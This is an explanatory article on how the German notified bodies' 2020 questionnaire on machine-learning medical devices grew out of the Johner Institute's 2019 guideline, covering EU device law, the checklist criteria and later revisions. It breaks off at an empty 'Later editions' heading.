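# Origins and first edition of the German notified bodies' questionnaire on AI in medical devices

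## Why did notified bodies want a common checklist for machine-learning devices?

The German notified bodies' questionnaire on artificial intelligence is a checklist for examining medical devices that use machine learning, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on example data rather than from rules written by a programmer. IG-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices in Germany, released it in November 2020. It builds on a guideline that the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device manufacturers, had compiled with outside experts a year earlier. Neither document is legally binding.

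### How a device reaches the EU market

No central European agency approves medical devices the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does in the United States. The manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a device meets the law, and then puts the CE mark on the product. Two 2017 regulations set the requirements. Regulation (EU) 2017/745, the MDR, covers medical devices in general, and Regulation (EU) 2017/746, the IVDR, covers in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on blood, tissue and other samples from the body. The MDR has applied since 26 May 2021, a year later than first planned, and the IVDR since 26 May 2022. When the questionnaire was released in November 2020, the older directives still governed the market while manufacturers and assessors prepared for the new rules.

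A notified body must take part in assessing all but the lowest-risk devices. Notified bodies are organisations, often private testing companies, that EU member states designate to check whether products meet EU law before they go on sale. Manufacturers may use any body designated for the relevant procedure and product category, according to *Notified Bodies*, a page from BfArM, Germany's federal institute for drugs and medical devices. The ZLG, a joint office of the German federal states, designates and monitors the German bodies.

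Whether a program needs a notified body depends on its risk class, which under the MDR runs from I through IIa and IIb to III. The European Union gave software a rule of its own, Rule 11 in Annex VIII. Software that supplies information for diagnostic or treatment decisions belongs in class IIa at least. It moves up to IIb if those decisions could lead to a serious deterioration in someone's health or to surgery, and to III if they could lead to death or irreversible harm. Software for monitoring physiological processes is also IIa, or IIb where changes in vital signs could mean immediate danger. Only what is left over falls in class I. A program that reads scans for signs of disease will therefore almost always need a notified body. (The IVDR has a separate scale, from A to D.)

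The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality management system, the procedures by which the company designs, builds and monitors its products. It also reviews the technical documentation, the file of evidence on the device. For in vitro diagnostics, the European Union requires this file to describe the software's algorithm and list the harmonised standards "or other solutions" that the manufacturer applied. Harmonised standards are European standards listed in the EU's Official Journal, and a manufacturer who meets one can presume to have met the matching legal requirement. Without one, the manufacturer has to argue that its own solution is good enough, and the assessor has to judge the argument.

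A certificate based on that judgement can last up to five years under Annex VII of the MDR as adopted. During that time, the notified body must audit the manufacturer at least once a year and provide for unannounced visits. It also samples technical documentation and must document how it reached its decisions.

IG-NB is a small association within this system. The Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), its entry in the German parliament's lobby register, lists ten members at the end of 2023, all of them organisations. Its address is at the TÜV-Verband, the association of German technical inspection companies, which runs its administration. Members use IG-NB to exchange experience, issue joint positions and coordinate with the ZLG. Its European counterpart, Team-NB, joined it in adopting a successor to the questionnaire in 2024.

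### What the law already required of software

Section 17 of the MDR's Annex I, as adopted by the European Union, applies to any device that contains software or consists of it, including machine-learning devices. Under 17.1, the manufacturer must design the device to ensure "repeatability, reliability and performance in line with their intended use" and must limit the risks if a single fault occurs. Under 17.2, the manufacturer must develop the software according to the state of the art, with attention to the development life cycle, risk management, information security, verification (checking that the software meets its specification) and validation (checking that it serves its intended purpose).

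The other two paragraphs of the section are more specific. One covers software on mobile devices, including the size and contrast ratio of the screen, and the other covers minimum hardware, networks and protection against unauthorised access. None of the four paragraphs mentions training data.

The Johner Institute's *Regulatory Requirements for Medical Devices with Machine Learning* pairs the two MDR paragraphs with parallel provisions in the IVDR, sections 16.1 and 16.2 of Annex I. The change was bigger for makers of diagnostic tests than for others because the previous directive on these tests had almost no explicit requirements for software development, as the Johner Institute notes elsewhere.

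One of these requirements, repeatability, is hard for continuously learning systems to meet, because their models keep changing through training after the device has entered use. The same scan might get one answer in March and another in June. Manufacturers must also submit planned changes to an approved design to the notified body beforehand, but a model that retrains itself in a hospital can come to differ from the version the assessor examined. Most devices do not learn in this way, however, and for an ordinary model, fixed before sale, the difficulty is determining what counts as "state of the art".

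For conventional software, assessors had standards to go by. The Johner Institute, in its article on regulatory requirements (undated, but from around 2020 to judge by the deadlines it mentions), recommended the same ones for machine learning:

| Standard | Subject | Use for a machine-learning device |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13485 | Quality management | Competence of staff; validation of the software used to collect and label data and to train models |
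| ISO 14971 | Risk management | Analysis of harm from wrong predictions |
| IEC 62304 | Software life cycle | Specification and checking of third-party software libraries |
| IEC 62366-1 | Usability | Description of intended users, patients and surroundings |

These standards are all relevant, and a manufacturer who ignored them would have deserved to fail an audit. But a manufacturer could follow every one and still leave the assessor unable to tell whether the model was any good.

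### A model that reads scans

Johner and Molnar (2019), in *Guideline for Manufacturers of Medical Devices using Machine Learning*, give the example of software that helps radiologists find cancer in CT images of the head. The manufacturer wants 95% of radiologists using the software to detect the cancer. It therefore sets a stricter requirement for the algorithm, which must flag 97 of every 100 scans in which cancer is present (a sensitivity of 97%).

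A manufacturer that follows IEC 62304 plans the development, writes down the requirements, reviews the code, runs unit tests and verifies third-party libraries, and an auditor can find all the records in order. But the code of a trained neural network mostly applies a very large set of numbers learned from the training data. Those numbers determine how the software interprets a scan, so a reviewer could approve every line of code without learning whether the product finds tumours.

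Manufacturers of diagnostic devices must demonstrate sensitivity and specificity under the general rules, so the assessor will also have test results to examine. How reliable those results are depends on the test data. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the test set holds 2,000 scans and that 1% of them, or 20, show cancer. If the model misses one, its measured sensitivity is 95%, and if it misses none, 100%, so a result of 97% is impossible. A perfect score on 20 cases is statistically compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true sensitivity as low as about 83%. With 200 cancer scans and six misses, the measured value would be 97% and the plausible range would shrink to roughly 94% to 99%. IEC 62304 doesn't specify whether that is enough, because it was not written with training data in mind.

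Johner and Molnar did not give a number either. They write in a footnote that a general figure is "hardly possible" because the amount of data needed depends on factors such as the signal-to-noise ratio, and for a rare disease it is the number of cases with the disease that matters. Their criterion is whether the manufacturer has set a number and explained why it is enough. The assessor must still judge whether the number is enough, but has the manufacturer's reasoning to examine.

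Labels raise a similar problem. Someone has to decide which scans show cancer before the model can learn from them. If that person is careless, the model learns the mistakes, and a test set labelled by the same person won't reveal them. Johner and Molnar want labels to be checked systematically, and suggest having several people label the same data and comparing their labels. The life-cycle standard has no equivalent step.

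Auditors could raise such points without a checklist, and the Johner Institute advised manufacturers to prepare to explain why they believed they had enough training data and why they considered their labelling standard the gold standard. But the institute wrote that notified bodies and authorities had "still not agreed on a uniform approach", so there was no agreement on what counted as an acceptable answer. Since manufacturers choose their notified body, the same evidence could in principle have satisfied one assessor and failed with another.

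### The reasons given at the time

In the annex to the 2019 guideline, Johner and Molnar give the fullest account of the motives for it. They wrote that manufacturers were increasingly using machine learning, often through methods too new to have established good practice, and that this created new risks for patients, users and third parties. The MDR and IVDR required devices to be safe, but concrete requirements for machine-learning products were "completely lacking", so notified bodies and authorities had as little guidance as manufacturers. Most other basic requirements had harmonised standards, but AI had none, so there was no accepted list of what the state of the art involved.

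In April 2019 the FDA published a draft framework for changes to machine-learning software. A manufacturer could describe planned modifications in advance and, once the agency had approved the plan, make them without a new submission. Johner and Molnar considered the American proposals unsuitable for setting requirements as early as the development stage. This seems mostly fair. The draft did include good machine-learning practice among its prerequisites, but it dealt mainly with changes to approved products, and a German assessor in 2019 first needed to know how to examine the original product. The guideline also states that safety has to be considered throughout a product's life and that testing alone is not enough, which was a reason not to rely only on a minimum accuracy score.

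Their last argument concerned time. They hoped for harmonised standards but expected these to take years, and offered the guideline for the interim only.

Two of the guideline's contributors came from TÜV SÜD, a large German inspection company and notified body. One of them, Abtin Rad, later complained more sharply in TÜV SÜD's *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices*, an undated press release for a white paper, that "the gap between the advanced technologies available now and the existing regulations" caused many difficulties for manufacturers seeking approval and might put patients at risk. The release presents IG-NB's checklist, which TÜV SÜD had helped compile, as a way to close the "compliance gap" for manufacturers.

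These statements deserve some skepticism. The Johner Institute sells advice to the manufacturers who were having difficulty, and the TÜV SÜD release was publicity written after the checklist appeared. The statements are also not independent, since Rad contributed to both.

There was also a reasonable case that the law had no gap. *Artificial Intelligence in EU Medical Device Legislation* (2021), published by COCIR, the European trade association for medical imaging and health IT, concludes that the MDR and IVDR, together with EU data protection law, are adequate for AI and that no new regulatory framework is necessary. It bases this partly on decades of safe and effective use of AI in medical devices. That argument is weaker than it looks, because COCIR counts expert systems and other older techniques as AI, and their record reveals little about neural networks trained on hospital data. Although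 COCIR opposed new legislation, it wanted practical guidance and international standards. It also proposed amending IEC 62304 so that manufacturers of devices that learn in use would have to define a protocol for changes to the algorithm. Its view of what assessors lacked in their daily work was therefore close to the one behind the guideline.

IG-NB's own reasons are harder to establish. Its entry in the Bundestag's lobby register lists only general aims, including the uniform application and interpretation of national and European rules, and does not mention the AI questionnaire. The entry also dates from 2026, although the association registered in 2024 and had existed for years before that. A shared checklist would plainly serve those aims. It would also have given individual assessors some cover, because they must document their decisions and answer to the ZLG for them, and questions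 shared by all the German bodies are easier to defend than one auditor's opinion. Both motives are plausible, but they are inferred from the association's position, and IG-NB is not known to have given either as a reason.

### The gap in late 2026

The expectation that standards would take years has so far proved correct. In late November 2026 the Johner Institute reported that there was still no harmonised standard specific to machine learning under the MDR or IVDR. The closest document is ISO/TS 24971-2, a technical specification that ISO (2026) published in June. It gives guidance on applying the risk management standard ISO 14971 to machine-learning devices, but excludes those that use large language models or generative AI. IEC 62366-3, a companion to the usability standard, is in development.

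The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence that entered into force in August 2024, will add binding duties. It treats an AI-based medical device as high-risk if a notified body has to take part in the conformity assessment. One harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286 on quality management, reached the Official Journal in October 2026, but it creates no presumption of conformity with the MDR or IVDR. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 as the date from which the high-risk duties apply to AI in products such as medical devices. They were postponed by an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that took effect in July 2026. The law firm COBALT attributes the delay to the fact that the harmonised standards, the conformity assessment systems and the Commission's guidelines were not ready.

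## How did the Johner Institute's guideline come about, and what did it ask?

Seven people are named on the guideline. Christian Johner of the Johner Institute compiled it with Christoph Molnar of LMU Munich, who wrote *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a free online book about explaining what models do. Andreas Purde and Abtin Rad came from TÜV SÜD, and Christian Dierks from the health-law firm Dierks + Company. Stefan Bunk was chief technology officer at the AI company Merantix, where Sven Piechottka worked in regulatory affairs. The Johner Institute writes that it developed the guideline "with notified bodies, manufacturers and AI experts", but TÜV SÜD is the only notified body on the list. The list includes no hospital, patient organisation or public authority.

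### What the authors stood to gain

Most of these people had a commercial stake in the result. The Johner Institute's *Medical devices with artificial intelligence* advertises paid services, and apparently dates from early 2019, since it announces video training for the second quarter of that year. The services include judging whether a client's data are sufficient and representative, establishing the ground truth (the correct answers against which a model is judged) and selecting models. The guideline calls for manufacturers to justify their choices on much the same points, and a manufacturer who can't write the justification may well hire someone who can. The institute was also selling training to notified bodies and authorities.

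TÜV SÜD's staff helped write criteria that their employer could apply to its own clients, and Merantix had a say in tests that its own products might face. There is no evidence that anyone shaped a criterion to favour an employer. The guideline's first stated aim is to explain what notified bodies expect, and people who carry out audits are the obvious source for that.

The terms of publication ease the worry somewhat. The guideline is free on GitHub, which publicly records each change to a document and who made it. Under its Creative Commons licence (BY-NC-SA), anyone may correct or extend the text for non-commercial purposes if they name the authors and share the result under the same terms. Nobody may sell the text, for example as a brochure, but rival consultants may use it in paid work, including audits. The institute therefore gave up the chance to charge for the text but kept the publicity.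 The public history doesn't show what the authors discussed before they uploaded anything.

### Written in a hurry

After the FDA published its draft framework in April 2019, the Johner Institute announced that it was developing a guideline "together with a notified body". Johner and Molnar wanted it out by July 2019, in German and English, so that manufacturers could act immediately. The English text carries the date 22 November 2019. (The German one may have been ready sooner.)

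The guideline shows signs of this haste in places. A criterion on descriptive statistics appears in two different parts of the chapter on data. Two consecutive criteria on how a model's predictions depend on its inputs are nearly identical. A footnote that should give examples of self-fulfilling prophecies contains only the words "Example 1 (criminalistics)". In the English version, releases are labelled "via one day", apparently because a translator mistook the software term "tag" for the German word for day.

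The guideline deliberately put speed first, and its annex acknowledges that this made compromises on agreement with other parties "possible inevitable" (sic). This looks like the right decision, since harmonised standards are still missing seven years later. But the guideline recorded the views of only seven people, so it was not an industry consensus.

### Rules for the process

Johner and Molnar's requirements apply to what the manufacturer does, from planning through to the period after sale, in line with their view that testing alone is not enough. They set no minimum accuracy and prescribe no type of model. New techniques kept appearing, and a text tied to one of them would soon have been out of date, so they kept to general concepts and did not claim to be complete.

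They also refused to draw up a fixed list of "controls", the standard protective measures used in information security, because a security measure can conflict with patient safety. To give an example that isn't theirs, a lock after three wrong passwords is sensible in an office but dangerous if it shuts a doctor out in an emergency. The right measures therefore depend on the device's intended use.

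Within these general concepts, they wanted the criteria to be as concrete as possible, and an assessor had to be able to mark each one as met or not met. A comments column adds references to standards, advice on implementation and tips for auditors, some as short as "Show this list".

Some practices do not suit every product or method, so manufacturers may leave items out but should "at least justify non-obvious exclusions". In practice the assessor would decide what counts as obvious. The guideline has no legal force, but it is presented as a description of the state of the art that the MDR requires, so an assessor who accepts that description can ask why a manufacturer departed from it.

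### The life cycle in about 160 criteria

The authors say that they limited themselves to requirements they considered particularly relevant and practicable. That still left 158 criteria, counting each table row once:

| Stage | Criteria | Example: the manufacturer has ... |
|---|---|---|
| Competencies | 4 | kept records showing that staff have the skills their roles require |
| Intended use and user needs | 21 | justified why machine learning is better than other methods |
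| Software requirements | 22 | determined how the system reacts to incomplete or wrongly formatted data |
| Data collection, labelling and processing | 32 | laid down how to test the competence of those who label the data |
| Model development | 30 | assessed performance separately for different features, as well as overall |
| Product development, instructions and validation | 28 | assessed whether users blindly trust or mistrust the results |
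| Release | 5 | created a plan for post-market surveillance |
| After release | 16 | described how it will find out whether its gold standard is still up to date |

The data and model stages account for 62 of the criteria, about two in five. Much of the rest would apply to any medical software, such as the criteria on screen size, response times and which files go into a delivery. The longest list, with 19 items, covers the instructions for use. Some of these items are routine, such as the version number, but others are less usual, including the data used for training, the factors that could worsen performance, and "possible ethical problems".

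A few criteria concern continuously learning systems. The manufacturer of such a system must consider a way to reset it to a known state, and must show quantitatively why its balance of risk and benefit is better than that of a fixed system. At release, two further criteria apply to products bound for the United States and cover the advance change plans in the FDA's draft.

### Leakage, locked test data and drift

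Label leakage occurs when the training data contain a clue to the right answer that has nothing to do with the disease. Johner and Molnar give the example of skin-cancer images that always include a ruler. A model trained on them can learn to detect rulers. It will then do well on test images from the same source but badly in a clinic that photographs moles without a ruler. The order of the files can also leak the answer if the healthy patients come first, as can the hospital's identity if all the severe cases come from one hospital.

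Their last example is several CT images of one patient. If that patient has a broken rib as well as cancer, the model may learn to recognise the rib. Another criterion addresses this by requiring all the data on one person to go into the same part of the split, whether training, validation or test. Suppose each patient contributes five images and the developer randomly assigns 20% of all images to the test set and the rest to training. For each test image, the chance that at least one of the patient's other four images is in the training data is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%.

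An assessor can check the split by comparing patient numbers. The leakage criterion is harder to check because it requires the manufacturer to have "examined and excluded" the possibility, and nobody can rule out every clue a network might find. An assessor can at most check that the manufacturer looked for the likely ones.

A second safeguard is that the development team must have no access to the test data. The manufacturer trains models on one part of the data, compares and adjusts them on the validation part, and keeps the test part for the end. If developers can see test results as they go, they will tend to keep whichever version scores best, and some of that score will be luck. For example, a model with a true sensitivity of 95% has about a 12% chance of reaching 97% on a test set with 200 cancer scans. If the team tries twenty such models and their errors are independent, the chance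 that at least one reaches 97% is over 90%. Real models tend to fail on the same difficult scans, so the true chance would be lower, but choosing the best score would still tend to overstate sensitivity. The criterion covers how the manufacturer keeps developers out, which an assessor can verify from access rights and logs.

Data drift occurs after a device is sold, when incoming data stop resembling the training data, for example because a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to see older patients. The surveillance plan must describe how the manufacturer would detect this and set thresholds at which it reconsiders whether the benefits still outweigh the risks. The guideline also notes that the device can change what it measures. If software predicts that a patient will deteriorate and the doctor therefore treats the patient earlier, the patient may not deteriorate. A threshold based on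 simple accuracy would count that useful prediction as a failure.

### From 95% of radiologists to 97% sensitivity

The guideline uses an example of head CT scans to show how a manufacturer should turn a medical aim into a technical requirement. The manufacturer aims for 95% of radiologists using the software to detect the cancer, and derives from this a required sensitivity of 97% for the algorithm.

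An assessor can check several requirements here. Both figures must be in writing, and a traceability matrix, a table that links each requirement to its origin, should connect them. The manufacturer must also have compared its figures with those of alternative methods, justified its gold standard (the reference that determines which scans show cancer), and reported how the model performed on the test data.

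The step from 95 to 97 is another matter, because the example gives no derivation. The two numbers do not even measure the same thing. One counts radiologists and the other counts scans. If the 95% stands for the average share of cancers that radiologists find with the software's help, a simple formula shows what is missing. Let *s* be the algorithm's sensitivity, *a* the share of its correct flags that radiologists accept, and *u* the share of the cancers it misses that they find on their own. The share of cancers found is then

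*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *u*

With *s* at 97%, and invented values of 96% for *a* and 80% for *u*, radiologists find 95.5% of cancers and the manufacturer meets its 95% target. Radiologists might come to rely on the software and stop looking closely at scans it has not flagged. If *u* fell to zero as a result, they would find 93.1% of cancers, and the manufacturer would miss its target even though the algorithm performed as well as before. To reach 95% with *u* at zero, radiologists would have to accept 97.9% of the correct flags.

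Johner and Molnar were aware of the danger. They wanted manufacturers to test for blind trust before release and to watch afterwards for changes in behaviour, such as radiologists no longer looking at the images. But they didn't connect either point to the 97%, so a manufacturer could satisfy all three criteria separately without working out whether that figure was high enough.

Sensitivity alone also doesn't limit false alarms, since a program that flagged every scan would have 100% sensitivity. The guideline lists specificity and positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, among the measures to consider, but the example omits them. In a set of 2,000 scans with 20 cancers, an algorithm with 97% sensitivity and 90% specificity would produce about 19 correct flags and 198 false ones. A radiologist who sees ten wrong flags for every right one may start to dismiss flags,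 which would lower *a* too.

### Can an assessor answer yes or no?

The Johner Institute was proudest of its guideline's yes-or-no criteria, and it still is. In an article it last revised in November 2026, the institute criticizes the many competing standards for lacking such criteria.

Many of the guideline's criteria pass this test, such as whether the instructions for use state the version. But at least 17 concern whether the manufacturer has justified a choice or given a reason for it. Fifteen of these are in the chapters on data and model development, where they make up about a quarter of the criteria. They cover the decisions that mostly determine a model's quality: the amount and source of the data, the labels, the input features, how the data are divided, the training settings and the final choice of model.

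The guideline doesn't specify whether "has justified" requires a good justification or only a written one. If a written one is enough, the assessor can answer with a clear yes or no, but a bad argument passes. If the justification must be good, the assessor has to use judgement again, and two assessors may disagree. A written argument still gives the assessor something to examine, but the promised simple verdict is most realistic for the least important items.

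The guideline has a different weakness on interpretability. Ten criteria carry the comment that they depend on the machine-learning method and "cannot be demanded as a general best practice". Six of these are among the eleven criteria on model evaluation, and concern techniques such as showing which input decided a single prediction, finding how far an input would have to change for the prediction to change, and imitating the model with a simple decision tree. For several, it is enough that the manufacturer "has considered" the technique. An assessor can insist that the manufacturer explain why it did not use a simpler model, but not that it explain what the chosen model does. The caution is reasonable, because some of these methods suit tables of laboratory values better than images, but it is odd given the Johner Institute's advice that auditors should no longer accept the statement that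 machine learning is a black box.

### The version for the ITU and WHO

Two months after the English text appeared, the institute submitted the guideline to a focus group on AI for health, which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, ran with the World Health Organization. ITU's *FG-AI4H Documents* (2020), the register for the group's meeting in Brasília, dates the submission to 20 January 2020, two days before the plenary sessions began, and marks it as late.

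Johner presented the guideline remotely, and ITU's *Report of the 8th meeting (Meeting H) of the Focus Group* (2020) contains the first recorded outside criticism of it. Participants wanted sample documents, and wanted the AI-specific items separated from those that apply to any software. A commenter from Malaysia said the checklist seemed suited to larger organisations with more control over production. The recorded reply was that the checklist tried to balance those organisations' needs with those of start-ups, but the minutes also acknowledge that it was written from the perspective of a European company. Someone pointed out that data scientists' methods do not necessarily fit those of epidemiologists. The items were not mandatory, though this could change if the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national authorities, adopted them.

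The authors allowed ITU to reuse the text as long as nobody else took it to sell. ITU (2020) filed the guideline alongside meeting notes that list the next steps, including merging it with other checklists and setting priorities for different markets. Johner and Pradeep Balachandran, a consultant from India, became editors of a document on regulation.

The resulting draft, known as DEL2.2, went to an online meeting in May 2020. ITU's *Guidelines for AI based medical device* (2020) follows the guideline's structure closely and repeats the 95% and 97% figures, again without a derivation. Its main advance is a set of rules for checklist items. Each item should cover a single point, have a yes-or-no answer, name the evidence required and take no more than a few minutes to check, and a non-expert should be able to verify it. Johner was thus helping to revise his own criteria against a stricter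 standard. The guideline's question was whether the manufacturer had set a gold standard and justified it. The draft instead has the item "There is a documented justification for the selected ground truth." This wording resolves the ambiguity by requiring only that a justification exist, so an assessor can tick the box in a minute without judging the quality of the argument.

Some of the people whom there had been no time to consult for the original contributed to later drafts. ITU's *Good practices for health applications of machine learning* (2021), the draft of January 2021 under a new title, lists contributors from the Danish Medicines Agency, Singapore's Health Sciences Authority and New Zealand's health ministry, as well as Molnar and Piechottka. It also adds a scheme for ranking requirements by priority, which the guideline never had. Molnar and Piechottka are still listed in the final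 version (ITU, 2023), which was published long after IG-NB issued its own questionnaire.

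## What did IG-NB publish in November 2020, and what did it take from the guideline?

IG-NB released the first edition of its questionnaire on 6 November 2020, just under a year after the date on the English guideline. The release date comes from the version history in the joint questionnaire of 2024, where IG-NB and Team-NB describe the 2020 edition as "the initial public version" and number it Version 2. The numbering suggests that a Version 1 circulated inside the association, but nothing confirms this.

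The first edition no longer seems to be publicly available. Searches for the German title, *Künstliche Intelligenz bei Medizinprodukten* ("artificial intelligence in medical devices"), lead to neither Version 1 nor Version 2. The first edition's length, structure, acknowledgements and claimed legal status are therefore unknown. The nearest thing to a contemporary description is the TÜV SÜD press release that calls IG-NB's document a comprehensive "Requirements Checklist", but the release is undated and does not identify the edition.

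The earliest questionnaire text available is the joint version from 2024, four years after the first edition. It has 28 pages and about 190 questions, while the 2019 guideline has 158 criteria. Comparing the two shows what survived from 2019 to 2024, but not exactly what German assessors were using in November 2020.

### Who traces the questionnaire to the guideline

The plainest claim comes from the Johner Institute. In the current version of its article on regulatory requirements, it lists the IG-NB and Team-NB questionnaires together and describes both as "based on the Johner Institute guidelines". In the March 2024 version, the institute had already written that the notified bodies developed their guide from its own, and called the result a must-read, "at least for German manufacturers". The version from around 2020 lists no questionnaire, but in it the institute invited notified bodies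 and authorities to send an email if they wanted to help develop its guidelines further.

The institute has a commercial interest in this claim, but other evidence supports it. TÜV SÜD wrote that it had helped compile IG-NB's checklist, and directed English-speaking readers to a translation on the Johner Institute's website. IG-NB is unlikely to have left the English version to a consultancy that had nothing to do with the text.

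The guideline's two authors from TÜV SÜD, Andreas Purde and Abtin Rad, are also among the joint questionnaire's 33 authors. That list dates from 2024, so it does not prove that either man worked on the first edition, although TÜV SÜD's statement makes it likely.

Johner and Molnar are not among the 33, and the joint questionnaire's list of references omits their guideline, although the guideline's licence requires anyone who builds on it to name them. IG-NB may have had separate permission, or an earlier edition may have included the credit. The institute recommends the questionnaire to its readers, so it does not seem to object strongly to the omission.

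### Sentences that survived

The wording is better evidence of the borrowing than any of these statements. Johner and Molnar justified their focus on processes by arguing that safety "can only be achieved through a process-oriented approach". The joint questionnaire repeats the argument, the phrase and the conclusion. Its editors changed "This guideline follows" to "This questionnaire follows", but still called the document "the guideline" in the next sentence.

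Both texts also say that manufacturers should cover every aspect in their procedures or plans "to ensure that the safety of the product is systematically guaranteed". One criterion became an ungrammatical question when "Does" was added to an otherwise unchanged statement with a plural subject: "Does the (software) development plans lay out the product-specific competences". A question about self-tests concerns the detection of "misconduct", apparently a translation of *Fehlverhalten*, which in German can mean either bad behaviour or a malfunction. That would fit a text that had passed through IG-NB's German editions.

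The 2020 edition probably contained these sentences, although the evidence does not prove it. Otherwise, IG-NB would have had to write a different questionnaire in 2020 and later replace parts of it with wording from 2019, which is hard to believe.

### Three criteria, from statement to question

The conversion itself was simple. The joint questionnaire turns most of the guideline's statements into questions and puts a list of references where the comments were:

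| Subject | Guideline (2019) | Joint questionnaire (2024) | References in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles | The manufacturer "has created a list of all roles" concerned with AI | "Does the manufacturer create a list of all roles" concerned with AI? | MDR and IVDR, Annex II; ISO 13485; ISO 14971; EN 62304; EN 82304-1 |
| Field data | The surveillance plan describes how the manufacturer collects information on whether field data match "the expected data or training data" | Does the plan describe "how and which information is collected" for this check? | MDR, Articles 83 and 84; IVDR, Articles 78 and 79; Annex III of both |
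| Ground truth | The plan describes how, and how often, the manufacturer will find out whether the ground truth or gold standard is "still up to date" | Does the plan describe how, and how often, it will find out whether this is "still current"? | The same as for field data |

The change of tense in the first row may be an accident of translation. Taken literally, the guideline's version requires a finished list, while the question is about the manufacturer's usual practice, but an assessor would ask to see the list in either case.

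The references matter more, because they connect the question to something binding or at least widely accepted. For the list of roles, the most relevant is clause 6.2 of ISO 13485, on the competence of staff. A company can't show that its staff are competent to build a machine-learning device if it hasn't worked out which of them will build it. The reference to the MDR is much weaker. It is to point 1.1(e) of Annex II, which requires the technical documentation to explain why the product counts as a medical device, a matter unrelated to staff.

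The references for field data fit better. Articles 83 and 84 of the MDR require manufacturers to plan and run a post-market surveillance system. Neither article mentions training data, but the criterion specifies something to monitor under this general duty.

The same articles support the question about the ground truth. If pathologists revise their definition of a tumour, some of the old labels become wrong. The software will still give the same answers, and its sensitivity measured against those labels will not change. Checking the incoming scans would not reveal the problem either, because the scans have not changed.

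The regulations and standards in the table already existed in 2020, so IG-NB could have included all of those references then, but it is unknown whether it did. Many of the other references must have been added later. For example, ten of the sixteen questions on data collection cite only BS/AAMI 34971 (2023) and ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022).

Five of the eight questions on labelling and six of the eleven on evaluating models have only a slash where the references should be. These gaps are in the parts most specific to machine learning, where assessors had the least guidance in 2019. The unreferenced questions rest on the authors' opinion, and the joint questionnaire describes all of its content as "best practice from the authors' point of view". IG-NB was able to be stricter about sources in its March 2023 questionnaire on cybersecurity, available as OpenRegulatory's *Questionnaire "Cybersecurity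 for Medical Devices"*, where the questions rest solely on the two regulations and official EU guidance.

### What changed by 2024

Johner and Molnar could have kept revising the guideline after 2019, and IG-NB issued several versions of its questionnaire. Each of the following changes could therefore have been made before, in or after the first edition.

The questionnaire omits the guideline's three items on the FDA's change protocols. Two applied at release, and the third required the surveillance plan to describe how, and how often, the manufacturer made such changes. A European notified body has no role in FDA approvals, so it made sense to remove them.

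The questionnaire also omitted several of the guideline's criteria for continuously learning systems, including the option of resetting the system to a known state and the quantitative comparison with a fixed system. These omissions are consistent with IG-NB's position, as reported by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), that such devices are in principle not certifiable.

Other omissions are harder to defend. The joint questionnaire drops the rule that all the data on one person must stay in the same part of the split, although this was one of the easiest to check. In the same position, it has a question about the "consistency of training data", with the example of a parameter's dispersion "due to accidental transfer to the general public". The meaning of this is unclear, but it may be what remains of the old criterion after editing and translation. The question on label leakage still covers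 the problem of splitting one person's data in principle, but it omits the guideline's example of several CT images from one patient.

The questionnaire also reworded, less clearly, the guideline's rule that developers must have no access to the test data. The manufacturer now has to document its safeguards against using test data "in both training and validating the model". Read literally, this would allow a team to use test data for one of the two, including for choosing the version with the best score. The editors presumably did not intend that, and a careful assessor could still detect it, because another question covers records of which data the manufacturer used at each stage.

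The questionnaire keeps the guideline's question about whether the gold standard is still current, but it has no direct equivalent of the criterion that the manufacturer must set a gold standard and justify the choice. The closest are the questions on how the manufacturer chose its labels and labelling criteria.

The joint questionnaire also omits much of the guideline's explanatory material, such as the ruler in the skin-cancer images and the example of 95% of radiologists and 97% sensitivity. It leaves out the comments that certain interpretability techniques "cannot be demanded as a general best practice". Manufacturers still only have to consider most of those techniques, but an assessor who has only the joint questionnaire won't see the warning against demanding more.

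IG-NB added eight questions about security risks specific to AI, such as poisoning attacks, in which someone tampers with the training data, and attempts to extract the model or its training data. The part on clinical evaluation grew from two items to nine, and two new questions cover the withdrawal of a product from use. IG-NB also replaced the guideline's unfinished footnote on self-fulfilling prophecies with a note on predictions that change the outcome they predict. The note recommends watching for shifts in the data and, where necessary, observing a control group that the predictions do not affect.

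Some of the new questions don't have yes-or-no answers, such as "How have the boundaries of safe operation been determined?" Such questions may well produce a more useful conversation than a box to tick, but they lack the yes-or-no format that the Johner Institute was proudest of.

### What the questions can and cannot require

IG-NB is an association and cannot create duties for manufacturers, so a criterion does not become law when IG-NB makes it an assessor's question. The joint questionnaire states that it "makes no claim to completeness or mandatory application". Answering yes to every question does not create a presumption of conformity either, because only compliance with harmonised standards or the EU's common specifications can do that.

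A "no" is therefore not a legal finding. A manufacturer that has no list of AI roles would have to answer the question with "no", but it may still meet the standard's requirement on competence if job descriptions and training records show that everyone who works on the model is qualified. To object, the notified body has to identify a requirement of the regulation that the manufacturer has failed to meet. For a question with a slash in place of references, the assessor would have to find that requirement without help, probably in the general duty to follow the state of the art.

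The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Requirements relating to notified bodies* (2025) explains that guidance is not compulsory, but that Annex VII of the MDR obliges notified bodies to take guidance and best-practice documents into consideration. The group consists of representatives of all the member states, and its views are not binding either. The questionnaire arguably falls under that Annex VII rule because notified bodies wrote it themselves. If it does, an assessor may depart from the questionnaire but should not ignore it.

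The MDR requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art but doesn't define what that means for machine learning. Notified bodies judge whether a manufacturer has met this requirement, and they have also published their own view of best practice, which makes the process somewhat circular. A manufacturer can argue for another method, but it has to persuade an organisation that has already published its preference.

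The more important change was that IG-NB's questionnaire put the guideline's points in the hands of the organisations that decide on certificates. In 2019, a manufacturer could still treat those points as the opinion of a consultancy and a few experts. The Johner Institute's current article calls the notified bodies' questionnaires a "must read" because notified bodies use them.

### Later editions

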